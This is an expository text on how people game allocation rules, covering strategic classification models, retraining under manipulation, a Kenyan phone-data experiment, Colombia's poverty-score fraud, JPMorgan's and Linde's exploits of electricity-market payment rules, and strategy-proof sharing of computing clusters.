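In the model, the allocator publishes a rule $f$ that gives every possible set of features either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features $x$ can change them to $y$ at a cost of $c(x,y)$. The person's best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; f(y) - c(x,y)$$

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale. Someone the rule would reject therefore looks for the lowest-cost change to their features that would get them accepted, and makes it if it costs less than 2. Everyone else leaves their features unchanged.

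The allocator wants its decisions to match $h(x)$, the right decision for the person's original features. It chooses the rule that solves

$$\max_{f}\; \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\right]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of features in the population. Ordinary machine learning would have $f(x)$ in place of $f(\Delta(x))$. Here the allocator judges each possible rule by the data that people would submit under that rule.

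Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 60 or more qualify. Acceptance is worth 10, and each point added to the observed score costs 0.5, perhaps for coaching that doesn't change the true score. No applicant will spend more than 10, so none will add more than 20 points.

| Cutoff | Accepted | Unqualified among them | Total cost to qualified applicants | Total cost to unqualified applicants |
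|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 750 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 60, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets in. With a cutoff of 80, an applicant with a true score of 60 just breaks even by reaching the cutoff (assume that they do), and nobody below 60 finds it worthwhile. The allocator then makes no mistakes, but half of the qualified applicants have to spend effort to get in.

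Finding the best rule can be much harder with many features than with a single score, where the allocator only has to choose a cutoff. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, where each set of features has its own cost however a person arrives at it, as with the books. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two people, at least one could take on the other's features at no cost. That is plausible for a single score, which anyone can lower at no cost, but much less so when one applicant has good grades and no work experience and another has the reverse. In the model in *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025), the best rule has a simple form, with only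 one or two cutoffs, even when people can partly imitate compliance.

Regulators also respond to manipulation by tightening requirements. European banks report their leverage ratio (core capital divided by total assets) every quarter, but their liquidity ratio (liquid assets divided by the net cash they expect to pay out over 30 days) every month. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) describes how some banks cut their liquid assets just before the end of a quarter, which raised the leverage ratio, and replenished them afterwards. The European Central Bank responded by raising the leverage requirement for six banks.

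Qiu and Shan prove that if a tester must never pass anyone unqualified, the best approach is to set tests stricter than the true criteria and give them in a fixed order, though some qualified candidates then fail. If the tester can first ask candidates about themselves, it can choose between two versions of the tests that together admit every qualified candidate and nobody else. In this model, the tester's objective doesn't include what candidates spend on passing.

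### Who pays for a higher cutoff

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) called that spending the social burden of a rule, meaning the least effort that qualified people need to be accepted. They proved that if an allocator improves its own results by making its rule more robust to manipulation, it also increases this burden. The table shows the same trade-off. Applicants spend a total of 1,000 on effort in every row, but each increase in accuracy shifts some of that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones.

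A higher cutoff is hardest on people who find it harder to gain points. Suppose a poorer group has the same true scores, but each point gained is a burden of 1 because its members have less money or free time. They can gain only 10 points, so a cutoff of 80 excludes everyone in the group with a true score below 70. Those with true scores between 60 and 70 get nothing, though they are as qualified as their richer rivals.

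Which group appears to bear the greater burden depends on how the allocator measures it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts only the effort that qualified people actually make, while Milli and colleagues also count the effort that those who gave up would have needed. By the first measure, the average burden on a qualified applicant is 2.5 in the richer group and 1.25 in the poorer one, which makes the poorer group look better off. By the second, it is 2.5 in the richer group and 5 in the poorer one.

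Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2019) showed how unequal costs can lead the allocator's best rule to accept some unqualified members of the advantaged group while rejecting qualified members of the other. A common cutoff of 75 has this effect here, because richer applicants get in with a true score of 55 while poorer ones need 65. If the allocator could see each applicant's group, it could avoid mistakes by setting a cutoff of 80 for richer applicants and 70 for poorer ones. But the law may forbid separate cutoffs, and they would give applicants a reason to claim to be poor.

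Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can also leave both groups worse off and benefit only the allocator, as Hu and colleagues found. This can happen in the example if the poorer group is the larger one. The common cutoff with the fewest mistakes is then 70, which admits every qualified applicant and some unqualified richer ones. A subsidy that halves the poorer group's cost to 0.5 per point lets the allocator eliminate its remaining mistakes by raising the cutoff to 80. A poorer applicant with a true score of 65 then spends 7.5 instead of 5, and one with 75 spends 2.5 instead of nothing. Qualified richer applicants also spend more, and unqualified ones lose their places. The subsidy would have helped the poorer group if the allocator had kept the cutoff at 70.

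### Gaming and real improvement

So far, the points applicants added to their scores have had no value to the allocator. If applicants instead raised their scores by learning what the score measures, the best cutoff would be 60. Everyone with a true score between 40 and 60 would study until they qualified, and all 600 accepted applicants would deserve their places. A cutoff of 80 would discourage 200 people from improving and wouldn't prevent any mistakes. An allocator therefore needs to know how people raise their scores before it can choose the right cutoff.

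A rule can also influence what people do. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2018) studied how a person divides effort among activities when an evaluator sees only the results. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to a student's exam mark and 3 to their homework mark, while an hour of copying adds 5 to homework and nothing to the exam. If homework counts for a share $w$ of the final mark and the exam for the rest, an hour of study adds 3 points to the final mark and an hour of copying adds $5w$, so students do best by studying as long as homework counts for less than 60%. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever any reasonable rule can induce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. But there are some activities that no rule can induce. For example, if copying improved both marks more than study did, no weights would make students study.

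People's distance from the cutoff also affects whether they game the rule or improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models this choice when the results of both are uncertain. If improvement is easy, people some way below the cutoff choose it, but those just below prefer gaming because a small boost will probably get them over it. If improvement is hard, everyone who makes an effort games the rule. Making improvement easier, for example by offering a cheap course, might therefore encourage more honest behaviour than refining the rule.

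Telling improvement from gaming requires knowing which features cause the outcome. Books in the home predict school results partly because of the kind of household that buys them, so buying more may not improve results. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020) proved that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes the outcome. A cautious allocator could use only features that it knows to be causes, but Björkegren and colleagues note that this can make predictions less accurate. For example, a lender that considers only the causes of repayment will turn down some applicants who would have repaid.

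### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

Many companies deal with manipulation by retraining the rule on recent data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) analysed this as a case of "performative prediction", in which a prediction changes what it is trying to predict. Write $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce when the allocator uses a rule with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss from its errors. Retraining comes to rest at a stable rule, which is the best response to the data that it produces itself:

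$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{S})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

An allocator that anticipates people's responses looks instead for the optimal rule:

$$\theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining can stop at a cutoff far from the best one. Suppose the allocator in the cutoff example starts at 60 and later learns who was really qualified. All 200 applicants who scored exactly 60 turn out to be unqualified, so it raises the cutoff to 61. Applicants adapt, and most of those who now score exactly 61 are unqualified, so it moves to 62. This continues until the cutoff reaches 70, where half of the applicants with that score are qualified. Raising the cutoff again looks pointless, because in the existing data it would exclude as many qualified applicants as unqualified ones. Retraining therefore stops at 70 and keeps accepting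 100 unqualified people, although a cutoff of 80 would accept none of them.

Retraining may also never converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the data change only slightly when the rule changes and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight simulated a case in which the data respond more strongly to the rule in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). The allocator predicts an outcome from three behaviours. The first is the most informative but also the easiest to change, and some people find manipulation ten times easier than others do.

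| Rule | Weight on first behaviour | Error on its training data | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After 1 retraining | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After 2 retrainings | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 3.54 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| After 1,001 retrainings | 0.30 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
| Anticipates manipulation | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The retrained rule always seems accurate on the data the allocator already has, then fails when people respond to it. The rule that anticipates manipulation does worst on the training data but far better in use. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers in this example to show how bad the results can get. When they simulated retraining with behaviour measured in Kenya, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the anticipating rule after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for predictions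 of income and more for predictions of intelligence.

Computational difficulty also limits how well an allocator can anticipate manipulation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best overall rule in strategic classification is computationally intractable, and studies rules that are only locally optimal. An allocator that uses hundreds of features may have to settle for a locally optimal rule.

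### A field experiment in Kenya

The Kenyan experiment tested whether anticipating manipulation works with real people. Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of how they used their phones. The app imitated those that lenders use to set credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner".

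The first stage measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others, the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. The model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If a person's normal level is $\bar{x}$ and the rule pays $\beta$ per action, they choose

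$$x^{*} = \bar{x} + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

where $c$ measures how costly the behaviour is to change. Dividing the random payments by the responses to them gives an estimate of $c$. For a payment of one US cent per action, the estimates imply about 29 extra texts sent in a week, two extra calls made, and slightly less than one extra call received. The average length of a person's calls hardly responded at all.

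People also differed in their ability to manipulate, with a participant at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as one at the 10th. These differences matter more than the average because, if everyone could shift a behaviour by the same amount, the allocator could subtract that amount, as the cutoff of 80 does in the earlier example. When people differ, an unusual number of texts may reflect either income or skill at gaming. The robust rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer. The robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents, and a further amount for evening texts, which were harder to change.

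In simulations, rules that left out all easily changed behaviours did worse, because some of those behaviours still carry useful information. If the people the allocator wants to reach are also better at changing a behaviour, the change itself can help identify them.

In the final stage, the app used complete rules to predict traits such as income, intelligence and marital status. Some participants saw only which trait it was predicting. Others also saw what each action was worth and could try different amounts on a calculator. The table gives the root-mean-square error in payments across all traits.

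| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule when disclosing limited the increase to 9.3%. The difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), although the difference for income alone was small enough that it could be.

The experiment shows that the method works, but only under mild conditions. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so the errors were large from the start. Participants could win at most about $10 a week, and people would presumably try much harder to get a large loan.

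A lender without the budget for such an experiment could ask people how easy each behaviour is to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations, using the answers substantially improved the prediction of income and did little harm to the prediction of intelligence.

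None of these rules accounts for the effort people put into manipulation. An allocator that cares about true welfare could count that effort as a loss in its objective. In an earlier version of the study, this typically made the rule rely more on behaviours that are hard to change, so fewer people wasted effort changing them.

### Do people respond as the model assumes?

The Kenyan data support some of the model's assumptions better than others. Responses rose roughly in proportion to the payment, as the model predicts, but people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. A version of the model that ignored unexplained differences in ability between individuals predicted the performance of disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed nobody would change their behaviour.

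*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 as evidence that real manipulation departs substantially from the assumption that people calculate their best response. It proposes a model based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. In one of the 2025 studies, Ebrahimi and colleagues combined theory with experiments in which people misjudged how much weight a rule gave to each feature. People who make this mistake put too much effort into some features and too little into others. This can help the allocator, because badly aimed manipulation is less effective, but it can also hurt, because qualified people may fail to do what the rule requires.

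The model also doesn't apply to all the data a rule might use. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that it suits continuing choices, such as tax compliance or meeting the conditions for a benefit, but not settled facts, such as a criminal record or a medical diagnosis. People can still lie about settled facts or hide them, but that is a problem for audits rather than for the choice of cutoff.

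### Colombia's poverty score

In the Kenyan experiment, participants could change only their own behaviour, but in Colombia most of the manipulation seems to have come from the officials who handled the data. From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households about their housing, education, income and access to utilities, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed records of about 18 million people.

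At first, many families thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before local elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula. From 1998, the number of families at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years. General household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, show no such drop.

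Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so manipulators usually changed the answers rather than the score itself. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All had the same supervisor, the same score of 31, and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, of whom 97% scored below 47. Families cheated too, and some reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But families acting separately could hardly have produced thousands of identical forms.

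Winning votes appears to have been one motive, since the drop at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close. The drop was somewhat smaller where there were more community organisations or newspaper readers, but this comparison is weaker evidence because such places differ in many other ways.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores lowered, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. These figures don't measure the harm, because a family whose true score was 49 was still poor and may have benefited a lot from insurance. But the money could have gone to poorer people, and politicians had a reason to favour supporters over those in need.

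A stricter cutoff would not have solved this problem. A stricter cutoff works in the earlier example because each point takes effort or money to gain, and an unqualified applicant needs more points than a qualified one. An official who can enter any answer can record a score of 31 almost as easily as 46. If the government had lowered the limit to 37, officials could have entered lower numbers. Only a real risk of detection would have made false entries less attractive to them.

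### Secrecy and disclosure

The Colombian government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret, which is understandable given the timing of the earlier manipulation. The Kenyan results also favour secrecy if only accuracy matters, since both rules made smaller errors when hidden. Participants who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see it.

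But a rule is harder to keep secret in practice than in an experiment. Each challenge in Kenya lasted only a week, and nobody who had seen a rule for a trait later faced a hidden rule for the same trait. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who worked out a rule that a lender had hidden from its borrowers. The fraudster spent several months studying the lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

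The same was true in Colombia, where officials received the formula but the public did not. The episode shows the danger of giving a rule to people who can change the data unobserved, but not what would have happened if families and newspapers had also known the formula. They might have learned which answers to give, but they could also have spotted a neighbour whose score was implausible.

Hiding a rule can also make its decisions worse. Suppose the allocator in the cutoff example sets a secret cutoff of 80, and applicants guess that it is 70. Those with true scores between 60 and 70 work their way up to 70 and fail. Those between 70 and 80 do nothing because they think they are safe, and they also fail. Half of the qualified applicants lose their places, and unqualified ones with scores above 50 waste their effort. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues (2021) defined the "price of opacity" as the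 extra error from hiding a rule that the allocator designed for strategic users, and they gave conditions under which it is positive. In Kenya it was negative, as the robust rule's error was $0.42 smaller when the rule was hidden. One likely reason is that the Kenyan payments rose smoothly with behaviour, so people who guessed wrong lost a little money rather than the whole payment. Secrecy is probably more harmful with a strict cutoff that qualified people can pass only by making an effort.

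Hiding a rule from the people subject to it can harm them in ways its error rate doesn't measure. A family that doesn't know how the government calculated its score can't notice that an official recorded the wrong number of rooms. An applicant who wants to improve can't tell what would help. For reasons like these, European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Giving people this information is often worth a small loss of accuracy.

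Before disclosing a rule, an allocator can estimate how much accuracy it would lose by doing so. Using data from the first stage of their experiment, Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that a disclosed robust rule would have an error 9.8% higher than a standard rule facing no manipulation. The actual increase over the hidden standard rule was 9.3%. If the estimated loss is small, there is little reason to keep the rule secret. If it is large, the rule probably depends on features that are easy to fake, and its accuracy will last only until somebody works out the rule.

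## Distorted bids and inflated demand in power markets and shared computing

Grid operators choose which power plants will run using software whose rules are public. Power companies submit bids every day, learn within hours which of their plants were chosen, and can adjust the next day's bids. A patient company can therefore study the software far more closely than a loan applicant can study a lender's. Between 2010 and 2012, a JPMorgan Chase subsidiary did this in California and the Midwest, and made large profits from power plants that were too expensive to compete.

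### How a grid operator chooses and pays power plants

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs a wholesale electricity market supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) describes how CAISO's software chooses which power plants to run. Owners state the cost of starting each plant, the cost of running it at its lowest stable output, and the price they want for each additional megawatt-hour. The software looks for the set of plants that meets demand at the lowest total cost. But every chosen plant receives the market price, which reflects only the bids for additional energy.

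A plant can therefore be in the cheapest set and still lose money. Suppose a plant asks $5,000 an hour to run at its minimum of 50 megawatts, or $100 per megawatt-hour, and the market price is $30. It earns $1,500 from the market, and CAISO adds the missing $3,500. Without these "make-whole" payments, the owner would have a reason to keep the plant off or to hide its fixed costs in its other bids.

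The payment covers the cost that the owner claims, which may be more than the actual cost. A higher claim therefore brings a higher payment, whereas under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule a winner's price depends only on other users' reports. CAISO let owners claim up to twice the estimated cost of running at minimum output. Within that limit, only competition restrained them, because the software would normally pass over a plant whose claimed cost was too high.

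Power plant owners first sell energy a day ahead. On the day itself, they can buy some of it back at the real-time price, in effect paying another plant to produce it.

### JPMorgan's bids

In 2008, JPMorgan took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns and acquired its right to sell the output of several gas-fired plants in southern California. The rent was about $170 million a year. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s and often cost more to run than the market price of electricity, which averaged $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. A utility had sublet them until at least the end of 2010, so in January 2010 JPMorgan rented two other units at Huntington Beach, partly to gain experience. It lost money on those units for eight months.

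FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) sets out what JPMorgan did next. The company admitted the facts, but neither admitted nor denied breaking any rules. Each unit could produce between 91 and about 225 megawatts. From 8 September 2010, JPMorgan asked about $8,200 an hour for the first 91, the most that CAISO allowed. For the other 134 it bid −$30 per megawatt-hour, the lowest bid allowed, which amounted to offering to pay for the chance to produce. At full output, the average price per megawatt-hour was

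$$\frac{8{,}200 - 134 \times 30}{225} \approx 19$$

dollars, well below the market price, so the software often chose the units.

JPMorgan did not have to pay the $30, because chosen plants receive the market price whatever they bid. It usually didn't produce the cheap energy either. On the day of delivery, it bid to buy that energy back at about 120% of the day-ahead price. This bid was often just above the real-time price, so the software turned the units down to their minimum.

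When CAISO calculated make-whole payments, it scaled a plant's costs and revenues by the share of its scheduled extra energy that it had delivered:

$$f = \frac{\text{delivered} - \text{minimum}}{\text{scheduled} - \text{minimum}}$$

The purpose was to avoid covering the cost of energy that a plant never produced. For a unit running at its minimum, $f$ is zero, so the calculation left out both the negative bids, which would have reduced the unit's claimed costs, and the market revenue. JPMorgan therefore received its full asking price for the first 91 megawatts on top of what the market paid for the same energy. The table works through one hour, assuming a price of $32 in both the day-ahead and real-time markets.

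| Item | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Sells 225 megawatt-hours a day ahead | 7,200 |
| Buys back 134 megawatt-hours | −4,288 |
| Fuel and other running costs | −4,100 |
| Result at market prices | −1,188 |
| Make-whole payment | 8,200 |
| Profit | 7,012 |

The real figures follow the same pattern. On 22 September, one unit lost $34,605 at market prices but received $159,987 in make-whole payments, for a net gain of $125,382. Over six months, the two units earned $21.9 million in the market, cost $29.5 million to run and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments, for a profit of $27 million before rent. CAISO estimated that such bidding led to about $57 million in overpayments between August 2010 and February 2011, which electricity buyers and exporters had to cover.

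Most of the harm was money transferred from those customers to JPMorgan, but some was waste. In the example, running the unit costs $4,100 in fuel and other expenses, while other plants would have sold the same energy for about $2,900. FERC's enforcement staff also concluded that the bids displaced other plants and distorted market prices.

When CAISO's market monitor asked about the bids in spring 2011, JPMorgan's staff said they wanted the units to be chosen and to respond to the real-time market. They did not mention make-whole payments. An internal presentation in January had described a successful new strategy that captured these payments, and a spreadsheet from the previous October had projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the bids kept working.

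### New strategies after each repair

In March 2011, CAISO asked FERC for an urgent rule change to stop the "observed exploitation" of its payments (*Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment*, 2011). Under the new formula, CAISO counted the revenue from all the extra energy a plant had sold a day ahead, even if the owner later bought it back. FERC approved the change in May, effective from 26 March.

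This fixed only the revenue side. The formula still ignored negative bids when it added up a plant's claimed costs, and JPMorgan had found other weaknesses. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011) describes these weaknesses without naming the company. One existed because the software planned each day separately. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of the day, so the software scheduled its units at high output until midnight. It then bid $999 for the two hours after midnight. The units could not slow down instantly, so CAISO had to pay $999 for energy with a market price of about $12 while they reduced output.

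Another strategy used the reserve services that keep the grid stable. JPMorgan sold these services for $1 and then offered energy at $999 in real time, so the software turned the bank's units down too far to provide them. CAISO's staff had to order the units back up by hand and pay the $999. Orders like these cost CAISO $3.6 million in five days.

CAISO's second repair, in June 2011, counted negative bids in full, excluded losses from winding down, and limited what plants could charge for these manual orders. The generating company NRG objected that reserves can become inaccessible without any strategic bidding, so the limit might also hurt honest owners. CAISO replied that a software update would prevent those cases. The rule on winding down looks well targeted, because CAISO calculated that in 2010, before anyone used the midnight strategy, it would have reduced payments to only nine units,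 by a total of $88,000.

JPMorgan submitted a plainly false report with its bids in the Midwest. On Saturday, 30 October 2010, it learned that the regional operator, MISO, had chosen its Michigan plant to run for the last four hours of Sunday. It then raised the plant's minimum running time for Monday from four hours to 20, and its price for most of those hours from $80 to $1,000. If an operator had not intervened, MISO would have paid about $2.5 million to keep the plant running, more than 20 times the cost of the gas. JPMorgan's compliance staff had warned the day before that a 20-hour minimum did not match the plant's design.

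Most of the other bids were within the permitted range, so FERC relied on a general ban on market manipulation. Its enforcement staff argued that the bids "falsely appeared economic" to the software. FERC has a general ban because nobody can list every possible scheme in advance, but honest bidders may not know what it covers. The generating company Calpine asked FERC to confirm that merely choosing the option that allowed high claims for minimum output would not count as a sign of wrongdoing. FERC declined to address the question in that case.

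JPMorgan bid according to its costs from July 2011 to February 2012, then began four more strategies, bringing the total to 12. It made very low bids for the three hours before midnight for units that had to run for at least 24 hours at a time. CAISO then often had to pay twice the estimated cost for the remaining 21 hours. By the end of 2012, JPMorgan's bidding had prompted five requests for rule changes. In the 2013 settlement, the bank agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged profits.

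That October, FERC approved lowering the limit on claimed costs from 200% to 150% of the estimate, according to the Troutman Energy Report. Batteries have since created new opportunities for gaming. FERC (2025) accepted a further change after CAISO warned that an owner could discharge a battery early, leave it too empty for a scheduled sale, and collect a make-whole payment for buying back the energy it could not deliver. CAISO's market-monitoring department (DMM, 2024) accepted the change as a temporary measure but warned that it would not fully remove the opportunity for gaming.

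### Inflated baselines

Grid operators also pay large consumers to use less electricity. They can measure what a factory uses, but they have to estimate what it would have used otherwise. They usually base this estimate, called the baseline, on past use, and pay for the difference between the baseline and actual use.

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how the industrial gas company Linde raised its baseline at an Indiana plant that needs up to 330 megawatts. MISO calculated the baseline by averaging the plant's use over certain days in the previous 45, normally leaving out days on which Linde had sold a reduction. If those days counted, a factory that really cut its use would lower its baseline and soon earn nothing. But the exclusion also let Linde influence which days counted, because it chose when to offer reductions.

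Linde worked out that seven days of heavy use would set its baseline for the next 38. Between December 2019 and February 2022, it ran the plant at a high level for an average of 6.5 days, then at a lower level for 41 days while it collected payments. It planned both levels in advance and did not change them when MISO accepted its offers. From 2020, it also ran some equipment solely to use more electricity, and vented the gases this produced.

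Suppose a plant normally uses 200 megawatts and electricity costs $30 per megawatt-hour. If it uses 300 megawatts for seven days, the extra electricity costs about $500,000. It then returns to 200 megawatts for 38 days and sells the 100-megawatt difference as a "reduction", which brings in about $2.7 million. The operator pays for a saving that never happened, and total consumption rises.

Linde received about $48.5 million between August 2017 and July 2022. The local utility through which it took part received another $7.7 million and passed its share of the costs on to its retail customers. In the settlement, both companies agreed to give up this money, and Linde agreed to pay a further $10.5 million, but neither admitted or denied a violation.

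Linde's meter readings were accurate, so better meters would not have helped. An operator could make baselines harder to inflate by choosing the baseline days itself. A company would then have to waste electricity for much longer to be sure of raising its baseline. Factories with irregular production would still have unreliable baselines.

### Sharing several resources on a computing cluster

Teams that share a computing cluster often belong to the same organisation and pay nothing to use it, but they still game its rules. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ali Ghodsi and colleagues describe a Yahoo cluster that had separate slots for two stages of data processing, called map and reduce. One user noticed that map slots were scarce and disguised all their map work as reduce work. Another search company offered dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, and soon found that users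 were adding infinite loops to their code.

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a strategy-proof rule for sharing several resources. A team's dominant resource is the one it needs the largest share of. The rule gives every team an equal share of its dominant resource and makes these shares as large as possible.

Suppose a cluster has 40 processors and 80 gigabytes of memory. Each of team A's tasks needs one processor and 6 gigabytes, while each of team B's needs three processors and 2 gigabytes. A's dominant resource is memory and B's is processors. The rule lets each team run ten tasks, which gives A 75% of the memory and B 75% of the processors. If the teams split each resource equally, each could run only six complete tasks.

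The table shows what happens if A misstates its needs under the rule and under an alternative from economics, which maximises the product of the two teams' task counts. Fractions are averages over time.

| A's claim per task | Tasks under dominant resource fairness (A, B) | Tasks under the product rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 processor, 6 GB (true) | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| 1.5 processors, 6 GB | 8.9, 8.9 | 10.7, 8.0 |
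| 1 processor, 8 GB | 7.5, 10 | 7.3, 10.9 |

A gains by exaggerating its need for processors under the product rule, but no lie can help it under dominant resource fairness. To run more than ten tasks, A would need more than 75% of the memory and more than ten processors. The rule would then also give B more than 75% of the processors, or more than 30, bringing the total above the 40 in the cluster.

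This protection covers what teams report about their tasks, and it depends on each task needing resources in fixed proportions. It does not stop anyone from running useless tasks, such as the endless loops. The rule also gives a team the same share whether its work is urgent or could wait a month.

### How repeated allocation creates new incentives

Over many rounds, an allocator can do better by letting a team use less in a quiet week and more before a deadline. This requires a record of past use, which users then have a reason to manipulate. If heavy use today earns a team a larger share next year, the team may run pointless jobs, much as Linde ran its equipment. If heavy use lowers its future priority, the team may hold back work it needs done now.

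Users can also manipulate what the allocator learns about scarcity. Suppose a provider has one computing slot per round and an average energy allowance of 2 units per round. Team L values a slot at 6 and uses 1 unit of energy, while team H values it at 5 and uses 3. The provider sets an internal price $\lambda$ per unit of energy and gives the slot to the team whose reported value minus energy cost is highest. When L wins, it pays the lowest value it could have reported and still won, which is $5 - 2\lambda$. After each round, $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 for every unit used above the allowance or falls by 0.5 for every unit below it.

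| Round | Internal price, L honest | L's gain | Internal price, L sits out round 1 | L's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 6 | | 7 |

When L sits out the first round, H wins and uses a lot of energy, so the provider raises the internal price. The increase hurts H more than L, and L then gets its slots more cheaply. L gains 1 overall, but the total value of the slots falls from 18 to 17 and energy use rises from 3 to 5 units. The payment rule makes truthful bidding the best strategy within each round, so L's manipulation works only because it affects later prices.

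### Infrequent updates and random rounds

If the provider kept the internal price at 1 for all three rounds, L would gain 9 by being honest but only 6 by sitting out the first round. Dai and colleagues therefore freeze internal prices for long blocks of rounds.

A user can still influence the price in the next block, so the mechanism also includes random rounds that penalize lying. Such a round could offer the slot to a random user at a random price and complete the sale if the user's reported value is at least that high. If a user values the slot at 6, reporting 8 might mean paying 7, and reporting 4 might mean missing a chance to buy at 5. Users don't know in advance which rounds are random, so every lie lowers their expected payoff from these rounds. Small lies lower it very little, which helps explain why the mechanism guarantees nearly truthful reports rather than perfectly truthful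 ones.

Infrequent updates make the provider slower to learn how scarce its resources are. Dai and colleagues call this the "price of incentives". In the simpler of their two mechanisms, the welfare loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $T^{2/3}$. The more advanced one reduces this to about $\sqrt{T}$ by forecasting demand, which is easier when users are nearly honest. The forecast and the internal price depend on each other, so the mechanism searches for a consistent pair. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the average loss per round would be about 1% of a slot's maximum value under the simpler mechanism and 0.1% under the other.

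Dai and colleagues also simulated users who learned by trial and error in games of 1,000 rounds. These users learned to misreport when the provider updated its prices after every round, but reported almost truthfully under the simpler of the two new mechanisms. The theory assumes that each user's values follow a fixed pattern and are independent from one round to the next, which isn't true of a research group whose demand builds before a conference deadline. The mechanism also requires users to pay, and its measure of welfare doesn't count those payments as a loss to them.

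### Artificial credits

Teams that can't pay each other can use artificial credits, which have no value outside the system. A team that claims every job is urgent runs out of credits for the jobs that really are urgent.

Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, propose a simple version for a resource such as a telescope that several labs share. Each lab has a fair share, and receives one credit for each night in that share. Every night, each lab either requests the telescope or doesn't, and the mechanism picks a winner at random from those that do. If $k$ labs make a request, the winner pays

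$$\frac{8}{3}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$$

credits. The price is 1.33 if there is only one request, 2 if there are three, and approaches 2.67 as the number grows. A winner with many rivals pays more because it deprives more labs of a night they wanted.

Lin and colleagues compare each lab's result with its ideal, the value of having the telescope on its favourite nights, up to its fair share. With four equal labs and 1,000 nights, a lab's ideal is the value of its best 250 nights. A lab that requests exactly those nights is guaranteed at least 62.5% of its ideal, less a margin that shrinks as the number of nights grows. This holds even if the other labs collude against it.

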